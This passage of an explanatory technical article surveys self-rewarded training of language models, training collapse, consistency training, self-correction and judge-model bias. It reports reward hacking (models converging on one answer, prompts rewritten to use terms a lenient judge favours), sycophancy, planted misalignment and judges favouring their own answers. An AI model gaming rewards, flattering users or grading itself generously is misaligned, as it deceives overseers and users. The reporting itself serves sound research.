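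Both results come from a Qwen model. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the votes may not account for the whole gain.

### How training collapses

The third collection in the Shafayat study, DAPO, had 17,398 mostly harder problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did with gold labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the level eventually reached with gold labels, and then fell sharply. The model also collapsed on one of the easier collections when the researchers trained it for more than two passes through the data.

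After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random words followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This maximizes a majority-vote reward, because a model that always gives one answer always agrees with itself. Shafayat and colleagues classify it as reward hacking, earning the reward without doing the intended task.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the same failure with science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, on 1,024 questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates and converged on answering 0 to every question. In two published examples, it had to calculate how much sugar to dissolve in 100 g of water and the top speed of a wheel. Its reasoning reached the correct result both times (68.4 g for the sugar), but it gave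 0 as the final answer. All the sampled solutions agreed on 0, so they earned the full reward.

Of the models tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its gains from majority voting. It had extra training in mathematics, like the model in the two earlier studies. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general model from another family, got worse at maths while its training reward rose. Rewarding self-certainty ended in collapse in every setting. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths, this happened after about 200 updates.

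Training on a very small set can be more stable. When Shafayat and colleagues applied their method to the 30 problems from one maths competition, accuracy improved a little and then stayed level. The model soon gave the same answer to each problem every time, so the advantages dropped to zero and learning stopped. A large collection always has new problems on which the solutions disagree, and these keep pushing the model towards greater consistency.

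### Why a vote shouldn't add any information

There is a simple argument that majority voting can't teach a model anything. All the votes come from the model, so with enough of them the winner is the answer the model was already most likely to give, and the vote adds no information about whether that answer is correct.

Suppose that a model chooses between two answers to a problem and gives the correct one either 60% or 40% of the time. More votes help in the first case and hurt in the second:

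| Votes | Majority right, model right 60% of the time | Majority right, model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

Training a model on its own majority answers should therefore make its single answers match those majority answers more often. Accuracy rises if the model was usually right before training. But training shouldn't correct the answer to a problem that the majority gets wrong, and single answers after training shouldn't be more accurate than the majority answers were before it.

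However, TTRL's single answers were better. Wilson and colleagues also found that majority-vote training had corrected some wrong majority answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in this way for 20 updates and tested it on the 134 hardest problems of MATH-500, almost none of which were in its training data. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these, and the trained model got 13 of the 66 right. That is about three times as many as would have changed by chance if the researchers had simply drawn new samples.

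### How unrelated errors cancel

Wilson and colleagues reply that this argument leaves out how problems affect each other during training. The algorithm adds up the gradients from a batch of problems and makes one change to the weights they share. At typical batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's answer to its own problem, and correct labels on other problems can outweigh it. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

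Wrong labels do more damage when their errors point in the same direction. Suppose a batch has 400 problems, and correct labels for all of them would move the weights 400 units in a useful direction. On 100 problems the majority is wrong, and each wrong label adds an error of 5 units at a right angle to the useful direction. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their total length grows only with the square root of their number, to 5 × √100 = 50 units. If they all point the same way, the total is 5 × 100 = 500 units.

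| Problems | Wrong labels | Useful change | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 400 | 50 (7° off course) | 500 (51° off course) |
| 1,600 | 400 | 1,600 | 100 (4° off course) | 2,000 (51° off course) |

A larger batch reduces the effect of unrelated errors but not of shared ones. If a language model classified the website's comments by their swear words, its majority answer would consistently be wrong about polite insults, however many comments the batch contained.

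#### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the update from majority votes into two parts:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) × gold update + misdirection.

The number β measures shrinkage, the share of the gold update that is missing. Shrinkage only makes the step smaller, much like a lower learning rate. Misdirection is the part at a right angle to the gold update. If R is its length divided by that of the gold update, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

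(1 − β)/√((1 − β)² + R²).

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. For Qwen3-4B-Base, β was 0.02 and R was 0.24 after 20 updates, so the cosine was 0.97, an angle of 14°.

Two gold updates differ if they come from different problems, because most of each gradient is specific to its problem. The researchers split the problems in half and found cosines of 0.37 to 0.84 between the two halves' gold updates, depending on the model. The majority-vote update from one half matched the gold update from the other almost as well. After correcting for this sampling noise, they estimated that the cosine between the majority-vote and gold updates was 1, within the margin of error, for all five models they examined.

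Between pairs of problems where the majority was right, the gold gradients had an average cosine of 0.022. This is small, but the part they share outweighs the rest in a batch of more than about 50 problems. The errors from majority voting were almost entirely unrelated from one problem to another, with an average cosine of 0.0004, no higher than for random rewards.

#### Flipping labels at random or by a rule

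The researchers then flipped some of the gold rewards for solutions by Qwen3-1.7B-Base, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. In one version, they chose which rewards to flip at random. In the other, they applied the same rule to every problem, flipping the rewards of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the corrected cosine with the gold update.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
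|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The values above 1 come from sampling error, and the random result at 30% is too noisy for a confidence interval. Even so, flipping 30% of rewards at random left the update pointing in the gold direction, while flipping about as many by the shared rule turned it slightly away.

A short calculation explains the random column. If each reward r, which is 0 or 1, flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes

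(1 − ε) × r + ε × (1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × r.

The first ε is the same for every solution, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the average. The remaining factor, 1 − 2ε, shrinks the update but doesn't change its direction. When ε is 30%, the update is on average 40% of its normal size.

The shared rule was deliberately extreme, so the test doesn't show how common such errors are in practice. On the same solutions, majority voting got 7.5% of the rewards wrong and had a cosine of 0.997. Self-certainty had a cosine of only 0.90, because it gives higher rewards to confident wording on every problem. On two Llama models, a version adjusted for solution length had a lower cosine, between 0.76 and 0.79. A deviation like this, repeated over hundreds of updates, could help explain why self-certainty collapsed in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tried.

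In a separate test in the Rahman study, the researchers replaced the gold label with the model's own most frequent wrong answer for a random share of the problems. With 30% of the labels wrong, training still worked about as well as with clean labels in most settings. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70% wrong, but Llama models got worse when 50% or more were wrong.

#### Why gold labels still win

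Training with majority votes and training with gold labels had different results, even though their updates pointed in nearly the same direction. After 20 updates, majority votes had raised the majority accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while gold labels had raised it to 84.5%. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 with gold labels.

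Majority voting thus produced about 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy but only a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. Most of the improvement came from making single answers more like the majority, so the argument that votes add no information is largely right about what this training does, but it is wrong that nothing else can improve.

Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain the remaining gap, and doubling the batch to 512 problems did not clearly close it. The errors from different updates were slightly related, with an average cosine of 0.03, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would, which may partly explain it. The runs were also very short, whereas the collapses in the other studies came after hundreds of updates, and this theory doesn't predict when a collapse will happen. But answering 0 to every question is an extreme case of a shared error,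 so once a model starts to favour one answer everywhere, the errors should no longer cancel.

### Consistency and planted faults

A bad habit can also be a shared error. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined whether training a model to be consistent strengthens its bad habits. They used 108 models with one of four faults, which they had planted by training seven open models on suitable examples:

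- **Reward hacking:** the model cheats on tasks, for instance by writing a program that works only for the known test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment:** after training on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky investments, the model gives harmful answers on other subjects too.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model judges restaurant reviews by an irrelevant feature, such as whether they mention the ambiance.
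- **Sycophancy:** the model agrees with a user's wrong answer, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. (It is 6.)

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five created pseudo-labels, for example by choosing the most confident of three answers or having the model revise its own draft. The other two trained the model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue in the prompt. None used a majority-vote reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about its effects.

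| Planted fault | Runs | Share in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and usually increased sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that the effects differed because sycophancy was the more stable behaviour. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, whereas the models cheated in many different ways. A model that agrees with everybody is already consistent, so rewarding consistency doesn't correct its sycophancy.

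#### When choosing the top-scored answer makes a fault worse

Some methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this selection makes a fault more common when higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and that choosing from more answers strengthens the effect. The fault becomes rarer when higher-scoring answers are less likely to show it.

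Suppose a model gives a sycophantic answer 40% of the time, and the developer keeps the most confident of three answers as the pseudo-label. If the sycophantic answers always have the highest confidence, the developer keeps one unless all three answers are honest, which happens 0.6³ = 22% of the time. The rate of sycophancy therefore rises to 78% in the pseudo-labels. If the sycophantic answers always have the lowest confidence, the rate falls to 0.4³ = 6%. If confidence and sycophancy are unrelated, it stays at 40%.

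A developer can check this condition before training by having people look for the fault in a sample of answers with high and low scores. In the experiments, however, the score was usually almost unrelated to the fault. In a test on reward hacking, using a single answer with no selection worked as well, or nearly as well, as choosing from several. Training on the model's own answers seems to have caused most of the reduction in reward hacking, regardless of which answers the method selected.

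Selection may matter more for sycophancy. When the researchers trained models on a single answer to each prompt, without scoring or revision, sycophancy fell by 0.7 percentage points. It rose by 4.2 points when they kept the most confident answer and by 7.8 points when the model revised its own draft.

These models were designed to be sycophantic, and the increase in sycophancy came mainly from models that had not already been trained to follow instructions. Among the Llama models compared, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in those without this training and was almost unchanged in those with it. Earlier research found that the methods with misleading cues reduce sycophancy in ordinary models, which are usually honest when the prompt contains no cue.

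Africa and Mani also measured how readily the models complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. They therefore recommend safety tests after this kind of training as well as before.

### When exploration prevents collapse

One way to prevent collapse is to reward variety as well as agreement. In reinforcement learning, exploration means anything that keeps a model trying different answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how strong it has to be with a mathematical model of training on a single problem. They find three regimes:

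- With weak exploration, the model always settles on one answer.
- With strong exploration, its answers always stay spread out.
- In between, the result depends on how spread out the answers were at the start.

In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and exploration pulls the model towards giving all answers equally often. With ten possible answers, the boundaries between the regimes are at exploration strengths of 0.10 and 0.28. If the leading answer starts at 30% and the others are equally likely, a strength of 0.23 is enough to prevent collapse. Once the leading answer has reached 50%, preventing collapse requires a strength of 0.28. Collapse is therefore easiest to prevent early in training. A higher sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, changes only the speed of the collapse.

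A more practical form of exploration is a bonus for rare answers. If N of the G solutions to a problem give the same answer, each of them receives an extra reward of c × ln(G/N). Suppose that seven of eight solutions agree. The odd one out earns no reward from the vote and a bonus of c × ln 8. Each of the other seven earns 1 plus a bonus of c × ln(8/7). The odd one comes out ahead if

c × ln 7 > 1,

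so c must be more than 0.51.

This holds if the developer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For seven 1s and one 0, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it widens the gap between the rewards from 1 to 3.02. A bonus added afterwards needs a c of about 1.55 to overcome this larger gap.

Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the initial majority was wrong on half of them. A bonus of 0.6 prevented nearly all collapse when added before the division, but left 62% to 77% of the problems collapsed when added afterwards. The table compares the results after 200 updates with the bonus added before the division and with no bonus.

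| | No bonus | Bonus of 0.6 before division |
|---|---|---|
| Problems collapsed onto one answer | 66–79% | 0–2% |
| Single answers correct (35.4% before training) | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 answers correct | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Best of 32 answers correct, chosen by a separate scoring model | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but eliminated nearly all of the improvement in single answers. That variety also had little practical benefit. When the scoring model chose among 32 answers from the untrained model, 60.3% of its choices were correct, more than with either kind of training.

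This kind of exploration treats all answers alike. Hwang and Hwang prove that in their model it never changes how the answers rank by probability, so it can keep a correct minority answer available but can't make it the majority. Their proof covers one problem at a time and leaves out the weights shared across problems. According to Wilson and colleagues, training does correct some wrong majorities through those shared weights.

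### Other proposed repairs

The most dependable fix is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their gold labels, and used them to find when accuracy was highest. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same point, so a developer could keep the version of the model from that point.

They also took majority votes from the original model and kept these labels fixed throughout training, so the labels could neither drift nor improve with the model. Training was more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that with labels from the current model. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered much less of the gold update.

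A third option is to train on easier problems. Shafayat and colleagues kept the one-third of DAPO problems on which the model agreed with itself most, which requires no gold labels. Training on these problems greatly delayed the collapse and reached about the same accuracy as training on the whole collection with gold labels. The selection could still include a problem that the model consistently gets wrong.

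RESTRAIN, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies less on the most common answer. It gives some credit to minority answers, penalises all the solutions to a problem when agreement is very low, and gives less weight to problems on which the model is inconsistent. If five votes went to 12 and two to 15, the answer 15 would still receive some credit.

Co-rewarding, another proposal from 2025, takes the label from a different source than the solutions it rewards. One version rewords each problem and uses the majority answer to one wording as the label for the other. A model that always answers 0 would pass this check, so the check helps only against errors that depend on the wording. A second version takes the labels from a copy of the model that changes more slowly. Slowly changing copies did not prevent long-run deterioration in image classifiers, so this version also needs long tests.

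Rahman and colleagues instead prepared the model before reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B had failed with majority-vote rewards, but it improved after they trained it on about 43,500 maths problems with written-out reasoning and correct final answers. The gains were larger if they had first trained it on 52 billion words and word fragments of mathematical text. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not work. The successful method adds external information before reinforcement learning, because someone or something had to check the answers.

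### Signs of collapse

A developer can watch for several warning signs during training:

- **The reward jumps.** In the Shafayat study, it rose suddenly just as accuracy on other problems fell.
- **The model moves away from its starting point.** The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current and original models' word probabilities rose sharply at the same time.
- **Unrelated problems get the same answer.** If 0 was the final answer to 2% of problems at the start and is now the answer to 20%, the developer should stop and read some solutions.
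- **Disagreement disappears.** If all the solutions now agree on problems that used to divide them, correct minority answers may have been lost.
- **The final answer doesn't follow from the reasoning.** The sugar problem is an example, and reading a few dozen solutions would reveal it.
- **Fewer solutions contain a readable final answer.** In the Wilson study, the share fell from 84% to 75% between updates 8 and 20, although majority accuracy had not yet fallen.
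- **The reward rises faster than accuracy.** In the same study, the gap between the two grew from 9 to 15 points with majority votes but stayed at 9 to 10 points with gold labels.

A developer can't diagnose a collapse from growing agreement alone, because a model that is learning the right answers also agrees with itself more often. When Wilson and colleagues trained on gold labels, the share of solutions that matched the majority rose almost as fast as when they rewarded agreement. The gap between reward and accuracy distinguishes the two cases, but a developer can measure it only on problems with gold labels.

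## Asking a model to judge its own answers

A developer can ask the model directly whether an answer is right, instead of counting votes. A language model used to grade answers, whether its own or another model's, is called a judge model. Its verdict can trigger a revision or decide between two answers, without changing the model's weights.

### When checking is easier than answering

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a search, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Checking is also easy when the task lists its requirements. If a user asks for a reply of under 100 words with no commas, the model can compare its reply with those two requirements.

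This advantage disappears when checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. A model that has never encountered "grelk" can't classify "a total grelk" or tell whether its classification is right. A model that has learned the swear-word rule will pass "People like you should never have children", and will approve that verdict when it checks it with the same rule. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies reporting that models judge answers more accurately on tasks they are good at themselves. A model is therefore likely to be least reliable as a judge on the questions it got wrong.

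### Rechecking without outside feedback

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own answer without new information. Huang and colleagues tested it in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) and found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks and sometimes got worse.

More recent results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. Average accuracy across several models rose from 75.1% to 81.8% on maths problems and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The second gain is probably inflated, because GPQA questions have four options and guessing would score 25%. A starting score below that suggests many first answers were missing or unreadable. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect depends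 on the task.

The broadest recent test is in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), where 29 models revised their answers to three sets of questions. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, GSM8K has school maths problems, and Corr2Cause has questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

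The result depends on three numbers. Write A for the share of answers that are right at first, H for the share of those that revision spoils, and R for the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H,

which is positive only if A is below R/(R + H). The table gives this break-even point for four of Zhang's combinations.

| Model and task | Right at first (A) | Spoiled (H) | Repaired (R) | Break-even | Change (points) |
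|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27.3% | 91% | −0.3 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors, but the larger one lost accuracy because it had far more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. The smaller model's gain also calls for some caution, because it normally solves most GSM8K problems when it can write out its working. Its score of 17.4% suggests that it had little room to do so on the first attempt.

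The main change since 2023 is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. Reinforcement learning can also train a model to check and correct itself. The DeepSeek and Phi models in the table are reasoning models, and they changed few of their right answers to wrong ones. But Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit a length limit on about half of its first attempts, so its result reflects reasoning that was often cut short. All 29 models have publicly available weights, and the leading commercial models of 2026 may behave differently. Even for them, the formula implies that a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to fix by revising and more right answers to spoil.

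The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five instructions on 11 models, starting from the same initial BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, with a neutral request lowering it least. Stronger encouragement to switch answers made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

A developer could also train a small classifier to decide when a revision is worthwhile. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, however, the selection rule for another model produced no improvement, although revising every answer would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't show that the test examples were separate from those used to build each rule. Training the rule also requires gold labels, which are outside information.

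### What outside feedback adds

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared revision with and without feedback on three tasks: following instructions with checkable requirements, answering factual questions and solving school maths problems. The models revised their answers once, and automatic checkers scored the results.

One version of the judge model gave feedback without the instruction it needed for the first task, the source passage for the second or the problem itself for the third. Another version received this evidence. The last row of the table shows feedback from a checker that had the correct results.

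| Feedback | Requirements met | Factual answers right | Maths solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| None, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Judge without the evidence | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the evidence | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Checker with the correct results | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Asking models to revise their answers slightly improved their instruction following but made their maths much worse, with 69 of 265 correct solutions becoming wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction and find a requirement it missed, but has nothing new to check in a finished calculation. An unexplained request to revise would then mainly lead the model to change a right answer.

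Bad feedback can be worse than none. On the instruction task, models that were only told to revise fixed 98 requirements and broke 56. When given reports from the judge that had not seen the instruction, they fixed 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the broken requirements, and the other 146 broke as a side effect of edits elsewhere. In a smaller test with three rounds of feedback, the share of requirements met fell after each round, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

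The checker shows why accuracy matters more than detail in feedback. On the factual and maths tasks, it flagged wrong answers without further detail and never flagged a right one, so H was zero and every repair was a gain. This is an upper limit, because a website that already had all the correct answers wouldn't need the model.

Giving the judge the evidence did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in the table, still made many false complaints about arithmetic. In a follow-up with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the same evidence led to gains of about 7, 16 and 6 points on the three tasks.

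A program test can show that an answer fails, and a search result can supply a missing fact. A person can do either, or add context, such as the friendship behind the chess comment. Kumar and colleagues didn't test human feedback, but the same conditions should apply to it. But a moderator who hasn't read the earlier messages could persuade the model to change a correct label.

### What a judge model must be shown

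In one case that Kumar and colleagues examined, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved a passage with a price range per square foot, then answered that the cost could not be determined from the passages. A judge model that received only this answer found no error in three attempts. Once it also received the passages, it identified the mistake.

The researchers tested three judge models on a larger set of claims, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it passes. Guessing scores 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the source text and 78% to 80% with it. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest did not make up for a missing source.

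Extra material helps the judge only if it suits the task. When the researchers supplied a source that belonged to a different question, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A correct reference answer can also mislead the judge. For news summaries, balanced accuracy was 77% with the original article but 62% when the judge also received a good human-written summary. An article can have many good summaries, and the judge seems to have flagged accurate sentences that the human summary left out. But for questions with a single correct answer, a judge that received that answer scored 92%, and one that received the source scored 85%.

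The judge may need only part of the source. When it saw just the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source and made slightly more false complaints. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for every complaint cut false complaints from 3.4 to 2.9 per error-free answer. For the website, these results suggest giving a judge model the relevant lines of the written policy and the messages before the comment, and asking it to cite the line that the comment breaks.

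These measurements come from particular datasets, and no person audited the scoring. Kumar and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before their experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested were correct as stated. The difference between judges that had the source and judges that didn't was among the more reliable findings.

### Self-preference

A judge model may also grade its own answers too generously, which researchers call self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models judging news summaries tended to favour their own, and that the preference was stronger in models better at recognising their own text. But a good model may favour its own summaries because they are better.

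Later studies therefore used questions with known answers and counted only the cases where the judge had been wrong and a rival right. Roytburg and colleagues argue that this is still not enough. If the judge couldn't solve the question, it may not be able to tell which answer is right, and a judge that guesses will choose its own answer half the time. They add a control:

1. Find questions that the judge answered wrongly and a rival answered correctly.
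2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the rival's.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from another model, and measure the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. Only the excess counts as self-preference.

For open-ended tasks, an answer counts as "wrong" if a panel of other models preferred the rival's answer. The table shows three of the results, two of them on MMLU exam questions.

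| Judge and task | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Without the control, all three judges would appear to favour themselves, but only the first one does.

Roytburg and colleagues describe their headline figures differently in the abstract and the main text, so the figures need careful reading. In the abstract, they write that 51% of the earlier findings remain statistically significant and that these cover 89.6% of total self-preference. In the main text, they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the difficulty of judging, which leaves only 10.4%.

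The detailed results support the second reading. Of 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 (52%) still show a significant excess, although chance could produce two or three. The 89.6% is the average reduction over the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. In those 50, judges gave their own wrong answers an average probability of 39%, of which about 5 percentage points was excess.

The excess varied widely between models. It was zero or negative in 21 of the 54 combinations, but on MMLU it rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the smallest model tested to 19.3 for the largest.

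One objection to the control is that a judge may be more likely to choose its own mistake than another model's, because the same misunderstanding affects both its answer and its judgment. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where the other model had given the same wrong answer. The results were similar but less precise, so a shared misunderstanding probably isn't the main explanation. The control affects whether the cause looks like favouritism or difficulty, but for a developer, a judge that gives its own wrong answers a 39% chance of beating correct ones is a poor check in either case.

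Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers of equal quality instead. They compared how often each of 20 models chose its own answer with a baseline that excluded its answers. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased. Scoring each aspect of an answer separately reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. Two other judge models decided which answers were equally good. On deliberately difficult pairs, their decisions matched human experts' decisions 79.8% of the time, so some of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal.

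### What happens when the judge is told who wrote an answer

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models' grades for their own and other models' work, with writing style removed. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, and all ten then graded the selections from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own selections higher grades on average than the other models' selections. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same grades, the difference between grades for a model's own selections and for others' was 0.003 points.

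They then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own received an average grade of about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's received about 4.5, regardless of their actual source. All ten judges gave higher grades under the "own" label. Compared with grades given without a label, the "own" label raised grades and the "another language model" label lowered them.

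The experiment covers one creative task, and the effect may be smaller where answers are clearly right or wrong. Hiding the author's identity is still an easy precaution. When a model rechecks an answer in the same conversation, the answer is usually marked as the model's own earlier reply. A developer could instead paste it into a new conversation without saying where it came from.

### When a judge model controls improvement

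Errors in judging can build up when a system changes itself to earn better grades. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such systems for contract review and code assessment. One language model rewrote the instructions for another, and the system kept the versions that scored best. The models' weights did not change, but the danger is similar to that of training a model on its own scores.

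The judge was consistently too lenient. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that never released the memory it used, while a human expert gave it 1. It also praised code for being "defensive" when the code silently discarded every error. These are shared errors, and a system that searches for higher scores can learn to exploit them. In one case, rewritten instructions told the model to use terms the judge favoured in its explanations. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no better at finding problems in contracts.

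Faulty labels caused similar problems. A software bug had marked some contracts as compliant when they weren't, including one that lacked required tax clauses. The model correctly reported the omission, the judge counted that as a mistake, and the system deleted the tax rules from the instructions. Some models also got perfect scores only because they had access to the expected answers.

Wahi rewrote the code judge's scoring guide four times without improving the judge. Having it give its reasons before the score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 23 to 28 of 54 code collections. The evidence for this change is weak, because the gain is small and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. More broadly, Wahi recommends letting fixed program checks override the judge. Wahi's report describes one person's experience, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases,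 but its examples show clearly how a score can rise while the system gets worse.

### Can consistency replace human labels?

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, propose testing a judge model by measuring whether it contradicts itself, which requires no human labels. Comparing the judge's verdicts with people's is the more obvious test, but they argue that human labels are a poor standard, citing two collections of preferences in which people agreed only 66% and 63% of the time.

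The test has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order, which makes 30 verdicts per question. The first measure is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For example, if a judge rates A above B, B above C and C above A, no ranking fits all three verdicts.

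When all six answers came from the same model and were hard to tell apart, Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent of the 13 judges tested, contradicted itself on 25.0% of pairs. GPT-5-Chat did so on 43.6%, although the abstract puts both models at "nearly a quarter". The second measure also gives a minimum error rate. On average, 4.1 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 30 verdicts had to change to make them consistent, so at least 14% were wrong. Some of these errors are harmless because the answers were almost equal in quality.

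But a consistent judge can still be wrong. If every verdict of a perfect judge were reversed, the new judge would be wrong about every pair in which one answer is better. It would still give the same verdict whichever answer came first, and it would still rank the answers without contradiction, but in reverse. Both of Feng and colleagues' measures would give the two judges the same score. More realistically, a judge that always prefers the longer answer would also look consistent, and so would a model that applies the swear-word rule to every comment.

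Feng and colleagues found that more consistent judges tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 across 13 existing models on two collections of labelled examples. They needed the labels to find this correlation. In these models, general ability probably improves both consistency and accuracy, but the correlation could disappear if developers began to train judges for consistency, because a judge can become more consistent by applying a wrong rule more strictly.

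The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers gave the two orders to different people. The human figure of 33.2% on the difficult pairs therefore measures how often annotators contradicted one another, while the models' figures measure how often each model contradicts itself.

The method's main advantage is its low cost. Feng and colleagues estimate that a full test costs less than $7, while the same number of human judgements would cost about $82,000. The website could use the test to reject judge models that contradict themselves too often, then compare the remaining ones with moderators' labels on a much smaller sample.

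## Measuring a model's accuracy with few human labels

To find out how often the website's classifier is right, moderators have to check some of its answers themselves. They have time for a few hundred, so the operators must decide which comments to check and how precise the result will be. With a judge model, the operators can learn more from the same labels, but only within limits.

### Why the sample must be random

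Suppose the classifier is unsure about 2,000 of the 10,000 comments and gets 60% of those 2,000 right. Its confidence averages 98% on the other 8,000, but it gets only 85% of them right. Its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 85% = 80%.

If moderators check only the doubtful comments, as they do in active learning, they will measure an accuracy of 60%. If the operators then assume that the classifier is right on 98% of the rest, they will estimate its overall accuracy at 90%. Of the 2,000 errors, 1,200 are in confident answers, so an audit has to include those answers too. The simplest way is to give every comment the same chance of selection.

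For a random sample of n comments and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). To get a margin of e, the website therefore needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e².

At 80% accuracy and a margin of 3 points, this is 3.84 × 0.16/0.0009, or about 683 labels.

| Accuracy | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
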